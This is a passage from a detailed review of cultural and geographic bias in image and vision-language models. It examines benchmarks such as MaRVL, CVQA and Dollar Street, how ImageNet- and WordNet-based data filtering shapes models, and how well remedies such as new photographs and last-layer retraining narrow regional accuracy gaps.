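| mBLIP before fine-tuning | 67.3% | 66.6% | −0.7 |
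| mBLIP after fine-tuning | 85.2% | 75.1% | −10.1 |

Fine-tuning improved mBLIP's scores on both MaRVL and NLVR2, the English test, but by about twice as much on NLVR2, so almost all of the 10-point gap between them appeared during fine-tuning. Culture could still explain the gap, because the training items showed ImageNet's concepts and not MaRVL's. But those items were also in English and came from the same source as NLVR2, which would favour NLVR2 whatever its concepts were.

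### Whose choices MaRVL records

Two people chose the pictures for each language and two to four wrote the captions, so one person's habits could affect a large part of a collection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they are not native speakers of some of the languages.

The people who named the concepts and selected the pictures may also have lived far from the places they represented. The researchers hired for both tasks through two websites, Prolific and Proz. Workers from Prolific lived mostly in North America and Western Europe, while those from Proz lived almost entirely in countries such as Indonesia, India, Turkey, China, Tanzania and Kenya. A Tamil speaker in Toronto, for example, can say what is common in Chennai but might be describing the city as it was twenty years ago.

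Asking for popular concepts kept out obscure folklore, but it also left out things that only some speakers know, and a vote among five people favours whatever the majority shares. Each language also stands for a single culture, although people speak Swahili in several East African countries and Tamil in both India and Sri Lanka. The pictures still came from the web and had to carry a licence that allows reuse, so native speakers could reject a misleading photograph of a kitchen but could only replace it with one that someone had already posted under such a licence.

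### Later scores on MaRVL

OpenAI's GPT-4V had closed the gap with English by 2024, as the table above shows. GPT-4o also closed it, scoring 82.3% on MaRVL and 81.8% in English, according to *Pangea* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024). Both models were still well below the 96% that people achieve. OpenAI has not disclosed their training data, so they may have seen items from either test.

Models that anyone can download did less well. Qwen2-VL-7B scored almost the same as GPT-4V in English, but only 54.8% in Swahili. Yue and colleagues trained an open model, Pangea, on 6 million instructions in 39 languages, and it scored 79.0% on MaRVL against 87.0% in English. Its training data included 93,000 items from NLVR2, which may account for some of the remaining gap, as it did for mBLIP.

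Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, trained Pangea further on millions of questions about people, places, foods and objects from 42 countries. Its score for recognising named entities rose by 15.1 points, but its MaRVL score rose by only 1.6. MaRVL's concepts are mostly everyday ones, and many of its captions depend on counting and comparing.

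Translation into English, which had helped every model in 2021, now hurt the strongest ones. GPT-4V's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 76.1% when Song and colleagues put the captions through Google Translate. One Mandarin caption described apples as green with a little cyan, which became "turquoise apples" in English. GPT-4V judged the original correctly and the translation wrongly. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), a test of reasoning about videos, similarly reports that accuracy was usually highest when the question was in the video's own language. Translating a test into English therefore no longer isolates the effect of unfamiliar concepts, because the translation adds errors.

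### Tests by local contributors

*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest effort described here that follows MaRVL's approach, with 10,374 multiple-choice questions about 5,239 pictures. Contributors from 30 countries, recruited through networks of language researchers, wrote each question in both a local language and English. About 89% of the contributors had lived in the country they described for more than 16 years.

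CVQA avoids some of MaRVL's limits. It treats Spanish in Mexico and Spanish in Spain as separate collections, and does the same for Indonesian and Javanese in Indonesia. Contributors could also use their own photographs, which no search engine had ranked. These were slightly harder than web pictures for some models and no harder for others. CLIP scored 41.2% on contributors' own pictures and 43.1% on web pictures. This is mild evidence against the idea that models fail mainly on scenes missing from the web, but the comparison is uneven because contributors had photographed food far more often than celebrities.

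Each CVQA question has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-4o scored 75.4% on the questions in English and 74.3% on the same questions in local languages. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, fell from 49.6% to 35.5%, and from 40% to 27.6% for Mongolian. These pairs of scores measure the effect of language well, because only the language changes. They can't measure the effect of unfamiliar concepts, since CVQA has no collection from an English-speaking culture for comparison. Romero and colleagues warn against ranking countries by score, because some contributors wrote much easier questions than others.

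*Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025) found that two-thirds of 23 multilingual tests rely on translation. Translated tests use the same pictures for every language, so their scores are comparable, but the content may suit only one culture. Tests with local pictures suit each culture better, but their scores are never strictly comparable. GPT-4V's higher score on MaRVL for Turkish (87.1%) than for Tamil (78.6%) may therefore reflect easier Turkish captions rather than better knowledge of Turkey.

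Tests from 2025 and 2026 are harder, and many go beyond objects. *IndicVisionBench* (2025) covers Indian culture in English and ten Indian languages. Gemini 2.5 did best. In every language, models had the most trouble with questions containing a false assumption. *ValueGround* (2026) tests whether models can connect pictures with the values of a given country. Average accuracy was 68.8% for the United States and 58.1% for Mexico. Accuracy for Germany, Britain and Australia was close to the US figure, while accuracy for Turkey, India, Brazil and Russia was close to Mexico's.

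*NormViz* (2026) uses pairs of pictures that differ in one culturally important detail, and models choose one of three labels for each picture, such as "culturally inappropriate". The best models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, got both pictures right in 20% to 25% of pairs, compared with about 11% for random guessing. These results show that cultural gaps persist in recent models, but not that object categories cause them, because the test covers values and manners, which are very different from ImageNet's categories.

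### The language a model learns from

Most recent vision-language models combine an image network with a language model that has already learned from text alone. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It From My Perspective*, tested whether the language of that text affects how well a model handles pictures from different cultures. They measured bias as a ratio:

bias = accuracy on Western items / accuracy on East Asian items

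A ratio of 1 means equal accuracy, and 1.5 means the model is one and a half times as accurate on Western items. The researchers built two sets of models with the same image network (CLIP) and the same training pictures. One set used the language model Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. The other used Baichuan 2, which is the same size but was trained on a balanced mix of English and Chinese.

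When the models answered questions about pictures in Chinese, the ratio was 1.50 with Llama 2 and 1.17 with Baichuan 2. The gap was larger when the models had to say what emotion a work of art evokes, a task where "Western" and "East Asian" refer to the answers of English-speaking and Chinese-speaking viewers. With Chinese prompts, the ratio for art was 1.82 with Llama 2 and 1.16 with Baichuan 2. With English prompts, it was 2.20 and 1.98. Chinese prompts helped much more if the language model had learned from plenty of Chinese text. Adding Chinese captions later, when the models learned to connect text with pictures, made no consistent difference to the question-answering results.

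Since the pictures were the same, the geography of the photographs can't explain these differences. Some of what looks like bias in image recognition must therefore come from text. The two language models also differ in their vocabularies and later training, among other things, so the language mixture may not account for the whole effect. The Western and East Asian questions came partly from different datasets, which makes the change between models more informative than the ratio.

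A lower ratio is not always an improvement. When Ananthram and colleagues switched an existing model, Qwen-VL, from English to Chinese questions, its ratio fell from 1.23 to 1.07. Its accuracy on Chinese items fell from 62.1% to 59.2%, and the ratio dropped only because accuracy on Western items fell further, from 76.2% to 63.2%.

Text may also help models less with recognition than with answering questions. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), several models scored above 70% at describing cultural concepts. They were more likely to recognise a concept if they could describe it, but the correlation between the two abilities was weak (0.16 to 0.37). A model may be able to explain what a *siheyuan* is and still fail to recognise one in a photograph. In discussing their Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 models, Ananthram and colleagues likewise report clear reductions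 in bias for questions and emotions, but none for naming the household objects in Dollar Street, which is the task closest to ImageNet's.

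## Does ImageNet still shape models trained on other data?

ImageNet can affect a model that never trained on its photographs. Developers judge models partly by their ImageNet accuracy, so they tend to favour training data that raises it. Some keep only web pictures that resemble ImageNet's, or use ImageNet photographs to search the web for similar ones. Others balance their data using a list of words taken partly from WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories. Experiments with such filters give the clearest evidence of cultural harm, though the harm is much greater for recognising landmarks and places than for naming household objects.

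### ImageNet accuracy as a measure of progress

If ImageNet were a good test for the whole world, models that did better on it would also do better on photographs from everywhere. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, checked this with 98 models. They compared each model's ImageNet accuracy with its accuracy on Dollar Street, on GeoDE and on standard robustness tests, which show familiar categories as drawings, for example, or in unusual positions. For each test they fitted a straight line to the models' scores and called its slope the progress rate:

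progress rate = points gained on the test / points gained on ImageNet

A rate of 1 means that a model with one more point on ImageNet tends to have one more point on the other test.

| Test | Gain across the models (points) | Progress rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs chosen in the same way as ImageNet's) | 37.7 | 1.18 |
| Robustness tests, average | 62.75 | 1.44 |
| GeoDE | 33.5 | not given |
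| Dollar Street | 18.9 | 0.53 |

Accuracy on the robustness tests therefore rose 2.7 times as fast as accuracy on Dollar Street. Richards and colleagues conclude that progress on photographs from around the world has lagged far behind.

GeoDE is weaker evidence for this conclusion. Models gained 33.5 points on it, close to the 37.7 they gained on ImageNet-V2, so progress on GeoDE looks slow mainly in comparison with the robustness tests, where early networks had more room to improve. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76% on ImageNet but only 30% on those tests.

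Dollar Street accuracy may have risen slowly partly because of the labels. Eighty of the 98 models could answer only with ImageNet-1K's categories, so the researchers used Gaviria Rojas and colleagues' list to match those categories to Dollar Street's labels. Better image recognition can't make up for a poor match, such as "washing machine" for washing clothes. One network scored 23.5% with these matches but 76.8% after the researchers retrained its last layer on Dollar Street's own labels. GeoDE needed a similar list, in which the ImageNet categories that counted as "house" were cliff dwelling, mobile home, barn, home theater and boathouse. ImageNet's categories can therefore limit scores even on tests designed to avoid its biases.

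The study also provides less evidence about other training data than its size suggests, because 75 of the 98 models had trained only on ImageNet. Another 18, mostly versions of CLIP, chose from Dollar Street's original labels, so the fitted line combines scores from two versions of the test.

### Do better models have wider gaps?

Richards and colleagues also measured the regional gap, which in both datasets was the difference in top-1 accuracy between Europe and Africa. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE, compared with averages of 14.5 and 5.0 for the older ResNets. In the study's 2023 version, this CLIP model did well on the usual tests, with an accuracy of 76.2% on ImageNet and 88.9% on a robustness test made of drawings and other depictions. Across all the models, the gap on Dollar Street grew from 5.4 points to 19.1 as ImageNet accuracy rose.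 Richards and colleagues conclude that progress on standard tests makes geographic inequality worse.

On GeoDE, however, models with higher ImageNet accuracy had neither wider nor narrower gaps. The growth on Dollar Street is also partly arithmetic. A model that recognises only 10% of objects in Europe can't have a gap of more than 10 points, so weak models have small gaps because they perform poorly everywhere.

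Accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, but this would also happen if accuracy in Europe had always been about twice as high. The network that scored 23.5% overall on Dollar Street had a gap of 17.1 points between the two regions. Its accuracy in Africa can't have been above that average, so its accuracy in Europe must have been at least 1.7 times as high. The ratio between the regions may therefore have changed little even though the gap in points tripled.

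Income also accounts for some of the gap. When Richards and colleagues compared homes in the same income quarter, one CLIP model was still 6.6 points less accurate for Africa than for Europe in one quarter and 8.7 points less accurate in another.

A developer can't predict a model's regional gap from its ImageNet score. Six ResNet-50s trained with different techniques scored between 76.3% and 78.6% on ImageNet, but their regional gaps ranged from 13.5 to 16.2 points on Dollar Street and from 3.1 to 5.5 points on GeoDE. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy had one of the widest Dollar Street gaps. Each technique was represented by only one network, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

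### Filtering the web for pictures like ImageNet's

Many captions on the web have little to do with their pictures, so developers usually discard much of what they collect. *DataComp* (2023) turned this selection into a contest. Participants choose pairs of pictures and captions, then train a CLIP model on them with the organisers' standard code, so that only the data differ between entries. The results include an average over 38 tests, but they list ImageNet accuracy first, in its own column.

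Several of the filters the organisers tried use ImageNet directly. One sorts the pool into clusters of similar pictures and keeps the clusters closest to ImageNet photographs. Another does the same with captions and the names of ImageNet's categories. The organisers built their best-known collection, DataComp-1B, by combining the picture filter with one that keeps the 30% of pairs whose captions best match their pictures, as scored by CLIP. A CLIP model trained on the resulting 1.4 billion pairs scored 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's original CLIP of the same size.

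Such a filter could easily remove unfamiliar versions of familiar things. If ImageNet's stoves are mostly modern gas cookers, a charcoal stove may fall into a cluster that is not close to any ImageNet photograph. But the filter is unlikely to be the main cause of DataComp-1B's geographic skew, because Basu and colleagues found much the same leading countries in the other two web collections they examined.

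### What English-only training gains and loses

Keeping only English captions is a more common filter, and Pouget and colleagues measured what it costs. Their models trained on English captions had a wider gap between rich and poor homes than models trained on translated captions from around the world. They also compared the models on ImageNet, on COCO (where the model has to find the right caption for a picture) and on tests with more varied origins:

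| Test | English captions | Worldwide captions | Worldwide captions, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| MaRVL's concepts | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |

A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would choose the English model, which had the lowest score on each of the other four tests. This is the best evidence that using ImageNet to compare models can lead developers to choose data that is worse for the rest of the world. However, the loss is only 1.0 to 1.7 points for objects and concepts, compared with 5.6 on the landmark test, which covers 884 sites in 84 countries. The English model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal.

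Pouget and colleagues tested the image networks without any text to find out whether the difference lay only in the names each model had learned. They trained a simple classifier to predict the country of a GeoDE photograph from the image network's output, using up to 25 examples per country. It was right 23.2% of the time with the English model and 36.5% with the model trained on translated captions, so the English model's image network had learned less about how places differ. But a model could get much better at predicting the country without getting better at naming objects.

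Most of the loss on ImageNet is avoidable. When the researchers trained a model on translated worldwide captions for five-sixths of training and on English captions for the rest, it matched the English model on ImageNet (70.3%) and scored 45.9% on landmarks. Mixing in extra English data from the start gave other trade-offs, such as 69.7% on ImageNet and 48.3% on landmarks.

A multilingual test in place of ImageNet would not necessarily have revealed the difference. Pouget and colleagues also tested the models on Crossmodal-3600, which has pictures from 36 language areas with captions by native speakers. When the captions were in English or translated into it, the differences between the models were not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that tourists took many of the non-Western pictures, and note that 12 of the 100 pictures for the Arab world show cars.

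### A hundred billion pairs without a filter

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) trained SigLIP models on 1, 10 or 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, without filtering them by language or quality. Every model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, so a model with 10 billion pairs went through each pair ten times. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model.

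| Test | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.4% | 75.1% | 0.7 |
| Naming objects in GeoDE | 95.1% | 95.2% | 0.1 |
| Naming objects in Dollar Street | 51.4% | 52.6% | 1.2 |
| Naming landmarks | 59.9% | 61.2% | 1.3 |
| Guessing the country in GeoDE | 49.8% | 52.4% | 2.6 |
| Guessing the country in Dollar Street | 40.9% | 46.3% | 5.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the extra data does little for "Western-centric" tests but clearly improves cultural diversity. The first conclusion fits the results, so a developer who tested only on ImageNet would see little reason to collect more data. The evidence for the second comes largely from tests of guessing countries. On naming household objects, the gains were about as small as on ImageNet.

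The extra data also made little difference to the gap between the poorest and richest groups in Dollar Street, which fell from 33.0 to 32.1 points for the largest model and rose from 29.8 to 30.4 for the middle-sized one. The paper nonetheless reports that disparities improve overall.

Even the unfiltered web data was unbalanced, with English making up 35% of it and Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together making up 0.8%. When the researchers raised each of these seven languages to 1%, the middle-sized model became 4.5 points better at guessing the country in GeoDE and 1.4 points better at recognizing landmarks. It lost 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.2 on naming objects in Dollar Street.

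### Quality filters within English

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues compared three sets of 5 billion English pairs. One was a random sample. For another, CLIP selected the pairs whose captions fitted best, and for the last, a classifier trained on web data did the same job. Because all three sets were in English, this separates the effect of quality filtering from that of language. After 30 billion training examples, accuracy was as follows:

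| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Classifier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| Naming objects in Dollar Street | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Naming objects in GeoDE | 93.8% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| Naming landmarks | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Guessing the country in GeoDE | 31.2% | 21.8% | 13.2% |

The CLIP filter gained 0.4 points on ImageNet and lost on every other test in the table. After 1 billion training examples, it was 3.5 points ahead on ImageNet and only 1.5 points behind at guessing countries, but by 30 billion the gap at guessing countries had grown to 9.4 points. A short trial run scored on ImageNet would therefore make the filter look much better than it turned out to be.

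Wang and colleagues write that models trained on filtered data do worse on tasks involving cultural diversity, and on average they do. But the classifier filter improved accuracy at naming objects in Dollar Street by 2.3 points. The CLIP filter lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for the richest homes and 0.8 for the poorest, which narrowed the income gap from 32.7 points to 30.1. These results don't support a general claim that quality filters reduce accuracy most for poor homes.

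Both this study and the one by Pouget and colleagues used the ImageNet matches to score Dollar Street, although their models can classify images using any list of names. This may be one reason why accuracy on Dollar Street stayed near 50% whatever data the models were trained on, and why differences were larger for landmarks, which have proper names.

### ImageNet photographs as search queries

DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels or captions, but its developers at Meta used ImageNet to choose the pictures. They started with several existing datasets, including ImageNet, and 1.2 billion pictures from the web. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a program found the web pictures whose numbers were closest to those of the pictures in the existing datasets. The program retrieved four web pictures for each photograph in ImageNet-21K and 32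 for each training photograph in ImageNet-1K.

| Part of DINOv2's training set | Pictures |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K itself | 14.2 million |
| Web pictures similar to ImageNet-21K's | 56.8 million |
| Web pictures similar to ImageNet-1K's | 41.0 million |
| Other datasets and pictures similar to theirs | 30.1 million |

Pictures from ImageNet, and others chosen because they looked similar, made up 79% of the 142 million pictures in Meta's collection. A search for similar pictures tends to repeat the typical examples in the query photographs. If most of the query photographs for "bread" show sliced loaves, so will most of the results. The results may not match the queries' geography as closely, because a sliced loaf could have been photographed in Jakarta. Meta has not released the collection, so other researchers can't count how many of its pictures come from each country.

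Among the 98 models that Richards and colleagues tested, DINOv2 had the smallest gap between Europe and Africa on GeoDE, at 2.5 points, though it still had a significant regional gap on Dollar Street. These results don't show that its data selection method made it unusually biased. Richards and colleagues see the small GeoDE gap as a sign that carefully selected training data can help. But DINOv2's data was selected for similarity to standard datasets, not for geographic balance, and its training method also differed from that of most other models in the study.

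DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025 as the successor to DINOv2, depends less on ImageNet for its pictures. Meta started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, used DINOv2 to sort them into clusters and sampled evenly across the clusters to get 1.7 billion. This method needs no list of categories and no query photographs. But Meta also added ImageNet itself and pictures similar to those in chosen datasets. A tenth of the training batches consisted only of ImageNet-1K photographs. ImageNet-1K has less than a thousandth as many pictures as the Instagram selection, so each of its photographs had far more influence than a typical one from Instagram.

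### WordNet as a word list

CLIP's developers at OpenAI chose its 400 million training pairs with the help of a word list but published only an outline of the method. Researchers at Meta reconstructed it for a model called MetaCLIP. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, describe how it works. The list has 500,000 entries, which come from all the synsets in the English WordNet and from words, word pairs and page titles in the English Wikipedia. A program looks for these entries in each caption and counts how many captions contain each one. It then limits the common entries. If *n* captions contain an entry, the probability of keeping a match is:

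probability = min(1, *t* / *n*)

The threshold *t* was 20,000 for CLIP and 170,000 for MetaCLIP. At the higher threshold, the program keeps every match for an entry found in fewer than 170,000 captions, while each match for an entry found in 17 million captions has a 1% chance of being kept.

This procedure does not use ImageNet, although MetaCLIP and ImageNet both draw on WordNet. A concept without a WordNet synset has no category in ImageNet, but MetaCLIP's list also includes entries from Wikipedia, so an English caption that mentions dosa will probably still match. WordNet's synsets, about 117,000 in total, make up less than a quarter of the list. MetaCLIP also limits the number of examples for each common entry, which gives rare concepts a larger share of the training data. The restriction to English captions is a more serious cultural limit, because it discards about half of the web.

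MetaCLIP 2 removes that restriction. Chuang and colleagues built a separate list for each language, using wordnets in 31 languages and Wikipedia in 329. Separate lists prevent confusion between words spelled the same in different languages, such as "mit", which means "with" in German but usually refers to a university in English. A program identifies the language of each caption and searches the caption for entries from that language's list.

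One threshold would not suit every language, since 170,000 captions is a small number for English but a huge one for Swahili. In the English data, entries below the threshold accounted for 6% of all matches. The researchers therefore set each language's threshold so that the entries below it also accounted for 6% of that language's matches.

The new lists still have some of the old weaknesses. Many wordnets are translations of the English one, and the smaller Wikipedias cover fewer topics. But any word that appears in a language's Wikipedia can now enter that language's list, even if it has no English equivalent.

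Earlier multilingual models had usually done worse in English than similar English-only ones. A multilingual SigLIP, for example, scored 1.5 points lower on ImageNet. MetaCLIP 2 had the same problem at the size of OpenAI's largest CLIP. With a larger network and more training in proportion to the added data, it reached 81.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.5% for the English-only version. Pouget and colleagues had kept the amount of training fixed, so adding worldwide captions meant training on fewer English ones. Some of the conflict they found between doing well on ImageNet and doing well on images from the rest of the world may therefore come from limited training and not from the data.

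Word lists can also affect models that train without text. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained Web-DINO, which learns from pictures alone, on 2 billion pictures that MetaCLIP's method had selected by their captions.

### ImageNet in 2026

ImageNet is still a standard test for vision encoders, the networks that turn pictures into numbers. The main results table in *SigLIP 2* starts with accuracy on ImageNet-1K and its variants, although the model is multilingual. Chuang and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy before any other result. One of their multilingual tests, Babel-ImageNet, uses ImageNet's pictures with the category names translated into other languages, so a model can score well in Swahili on concepts that were chosen in English.

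These encoders matter because most multimodal chatbots with published designs contain one. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares CLIP, MetaCLIP 2, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and DINOv3 for this use. All five have some connection to ImageNet or WordNet. CLIP and MetaCLIP 2 are connected through the word list, and the two DINO models through the selection of pictures. SigLIP 2's connection is looser. According to Chuang and colleagues, 90% of its training data is in English, a choice that put English results ahead of multilingual ones. Such a choice helps a model score well on ImageNet, but it also helps on COCO, and a developer might make it simply because most customers write in English.

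For current multimodal models, the choice of captions and filters therefore probably matters more than ImageNet's photographs or WordNet's synsets. Changing the text network later can't easily undo the effects of that choice. For example, *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) adapts MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP 2 by retraining only the first few layers of their text networks. The image networks don't change, so the models may learn new words but still process images as before.

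The effect of an encoder's training data may also shrink once the encoder is part of a larger model. Wang and colleagues put their middle-sized encoders into PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, and trained it further on each task. A hundred times more web data then made almost no difference on MaRVL. Versions with encoders trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs scored 76.7%, 76.2% and 76.6% in one set-up and 76.3%, 76.8% and 77.0% in another. The experiment varied the amount of data but not the filter, so a strict English or CLIP filter could still have a lasting effect.

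Nobody outside the companies can trace any of these influences in the leading commercial models, because the developers don't publish enough about their training data. Those models are also tested on many tasks besides ImageNet, including questions about documents, charts and videos, so their developers have less reason to select data to improve ImageNet scores.

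## Which remedies have been tried, and how well do they work?

Training a model on labelled photographs from the places where it does badly has improved it more than most cheaper remedies, but someone has to take, check and pay for those photographs. The cheaper remedies use unlabelled photographs or give the model written descriptions of what objects look like in different countries. Most have improved results by only a few percentage points or not at all.

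Three studies measured the regional gap before and after a remedy. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced most of a set of ImageNet photographs with photographs from GeoDE. Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on Dollar Street. Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues changed the text that CLIP compares with a picture, first without training and then with some training on European photographs (*Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition*, 2024).

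| Remedy | Test | Africa | Europe | Regional gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE photographs in place of most ImageNet ones | GeoDE | 62.7% → 86.7% | 69.9% → 90.0% | 7.2 → 3.6 |
| Last layer retrained on Dollar Street | Dollar Street | not given | not given | 17.1 → 5.5 |
| Country names and descriptions in CLIP's text | Dollar Street | 46.9% → 50.8% | 64.3% → 65.5% | 17.4 → 14.7 |
| The same, with training on European photographs | Dollar Street | 54.4% → 57.2% | 73.1% → 73.6% | 18.7 → 16.4 |

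Before each remedy, accuracy was highest for Europe and lowest for Africa. After training with GeoDE, accuracy was lowest for East Asia, at 86.4%. In the last row, "before" means a similar training method without the country names and descriptions.

### Paying for new photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues trained the last layer of the same network twice, each time on 38,353 photographs. The first set came entirely from ImageNet. The second had 29,820 photographs from GeoDE, 4,970 from each of the six regions, and 8,533 from ImageNet. Because the sets were the same size, the improvement can't come from having more photographs.

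Geography doesn't explain all of the improvement either. Accuracy rose by 24.0 points for Africa, but also by 20.1 for Europe, which had started with the highest accuracy. The test photographs also came from GeoDE, and a simple classifier could tell GeoDE's pictures from ImageNet's 96% of the time, so much of the improvement probably came from learning what GeoDE's pictures look like. Africa's extra 3.9 points may partly reflect its lower starting accuracy, since errors fell by about two-thirds in both regions.

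Another experiment gives better evidence that geography matters. The researchers added one region's photographs at a time and used accuracy in Europe as a control (or in the Americas, when they added European photographs). Each region's photographs raised accuracy more in that region than in the control, and accuracy was still rising when the photographs ran out. Africa and East Asia had the largest gains for the most categories, so it would be sensible to buy more photographs from those regions.

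The GeoDE photographs also raised accuracy on Dollar Street from 60% to 69% across 13 shared categories. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures but fell from 89% to 85% for stoves, possibly because GeoDE's definition of a stove left out wood and charcoal. The paper doesn't break these results down by region or income, so it's unclear whether the gaps between regions or income groups narrowed.

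GeoDE's 61,940 photographs cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, a new ImageNet-1K training set would cost about $1.4 million and a new ImageNet-21K about $15 million. These sums are large for a university but small for a company that trains leading models. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that web scraping is cheaper but give no price for it.

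New photographs improve a classifier much more if they resemble the ones it will be used on. In a test on Dollar Street photographs, a classifier needed 3,000 training photographs from GeoDE to match one trained on 250 from Dollar Street. In a test on GeoDE photographs, a classifier trained on all 4,788 Dollar Street photographs available for the same categories still did worse than one trained on 250 from GeoDE.

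### Retraining only the last layer

The inner layers of a classifier turn a photograph *x* into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*). The last layer has its own list of weights, *w*, for each category *c*, and calculates a score:

score(*c*) = *w*<sub>*c*</sub> · *f*(*x*) + *b*<sub>*c*</sub>

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results, and *b* is a constant for each category. Retraining the last layer means learning new values of *w* and *b* from new photographs while leaving *f* unchanged. This takes little computing, but it can work only if the inner layers already detect the features that distinguish an object such as a charcoal stove.

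In the 2023 version of their study, Richards and colleagues retrained a network that had been pretrained on ImageNet, going through Dollar Street's training photographs five times. This narrowed the gap on Dollar Street by 68% and the gap on GeoDE by 66%, from 4.9 points to 1.6. The paper describes both reductions as "over two-thirds", though the GeoDE figure is slightly less. Average accuracy on GeoDE rose from 65.4% to 77.0%.

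The retraining also changed which answers counted as correct on Dollar Street. Before retraining, the network had to use the imperfect ImageNet matches, which probably lowered scores most for poor homes. Buettner and colleagues' results suggest that better labels alone would not close the gap. When they trained CLIP on only European photographs, using Dollar Street's own labels, its accuracy was still more than 18 points lower for Africa than for Europe. They used a different network and method, so the comparison is indirect.

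The gain carried over to GeoDE, whose photographs were taken by other people under other instructions, but this doesn't establish that it extends to new categories. Richards and colleagues describe GeoDE as having a different set of classes, yet the 20 categories they tested, such as chairs and stoves, all share ImageNet labels with Dollar Street. Each category has its own weights in the model's last layer, so retraining has no examples with which to improve the weights for a category without new photographs, and it may even lower that category's scores.

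Whether the benefits of retraining carry over to new regions is also untested. Dollar Street covers Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe, which include all of GeoDE's regions, so GeoDE has no new region to test on. A direct test would leave Africa out of the retraining data and then measure accuracy on photographs from Africa.

Changing the training procedure without new photographs achieved much less. Of the five techniques that Richards and colleagues compared, only AugMix narrowed the gap on both tests, by 1.9 points on GeoDE and 0.9 on Dollar Street. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of distorted copies of each picture.

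### The Inclusive Images competition

In 2018, Google researchers and Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, ran a competition to encourage methods that work for places and cultures with few or no training photographs (Sculley, Ivanov and colleagues, 2019, *The Inclusive Images Competition*). Contestants trained their networks on 1.7 million photographs from Open Images, not ImageNet, and could not use other data or pretrained networks. The networks had to tag photographs with any of 7,178 labels. The organisers scored them on hidden photographs from a different, undisclosed mix of places.

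The organisers also released 33,000 photographs from another mix of places, with labels for 1,000 of them. Ostyakov and Nikolenko (2019), in *Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks for Geographical Domain Shift*, describe how they won by retraining the last layers of several networks on those 1,000 photographs. The competition used this score:

F<sub>2</sub> = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

The table shows scores for several combinations of networks. *P* is the share of a network's tags that are right, and *R*, which counts for more, is the share of the right tags that it found.

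| Networks | Photographs like the training set | Hidden photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 0.741 | 0.248 |
| Retrained on the new photographs only | 0.358 | 0.382 |
| Retrained on new and original photographs equally | 0.715 | 0.347 |
| Winning combination of all types | 0.625 | 0.392 |

Retraining on a thousand photographs raised the score on the hidden set by about half, but using only those photographs halved the score on photographs of the original kind. Mixing in original photographs seems to avoid most of this loss, though the score of 0.715 may be too high because some of the test photographs were also used in the retraining.

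The competition was a weaker test of how models handle unfamiliar objects than it was meant to be. Ostyakov and Nikolenko looked through the photographs and found that most categories looked much the same in both sets. They concluded that the main problem was how often each label occurred, which retraining the last layer can correct. They also found that the 1,000 photographs and the hidden ones had a similar geographic mix, and they attributed most of their advantage over more elaborate methods to this similarity. Their result is good evidence that it helps to collect a few labelled photographs from the place where people will use a model, but not that the improvement carries over to places without such photographs.

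### Learning from unlabelled photographs

In unsupervised domain adaptation, a network learns from labelled photographs from one place and unlabelled ones from another. Most methods train it to represent the two sets in similar ways, so that what it learns from the labels also applies to the unlabelled set. Kalluri and colleagues tried eight such methods on GeoNet's American and Asian photographs. A network trained only on the American photographs correctly named 37.0% of the objects in the Asian ones. All eight methods did worse, scoring between 25.6% and 36.7%. Training on labelled Asian photographs gave 60.4%. The methods also failed to improve top-1 accuracy when adapting from Asian to American photographs, or when the task was to name scenes instead of objects.

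To analyse the problem, Kalluri and colleagues expressed their three kinds of difference between places as a formula:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*b* | *y*) × *P*(*f* | *y*) × *P*(*y*)

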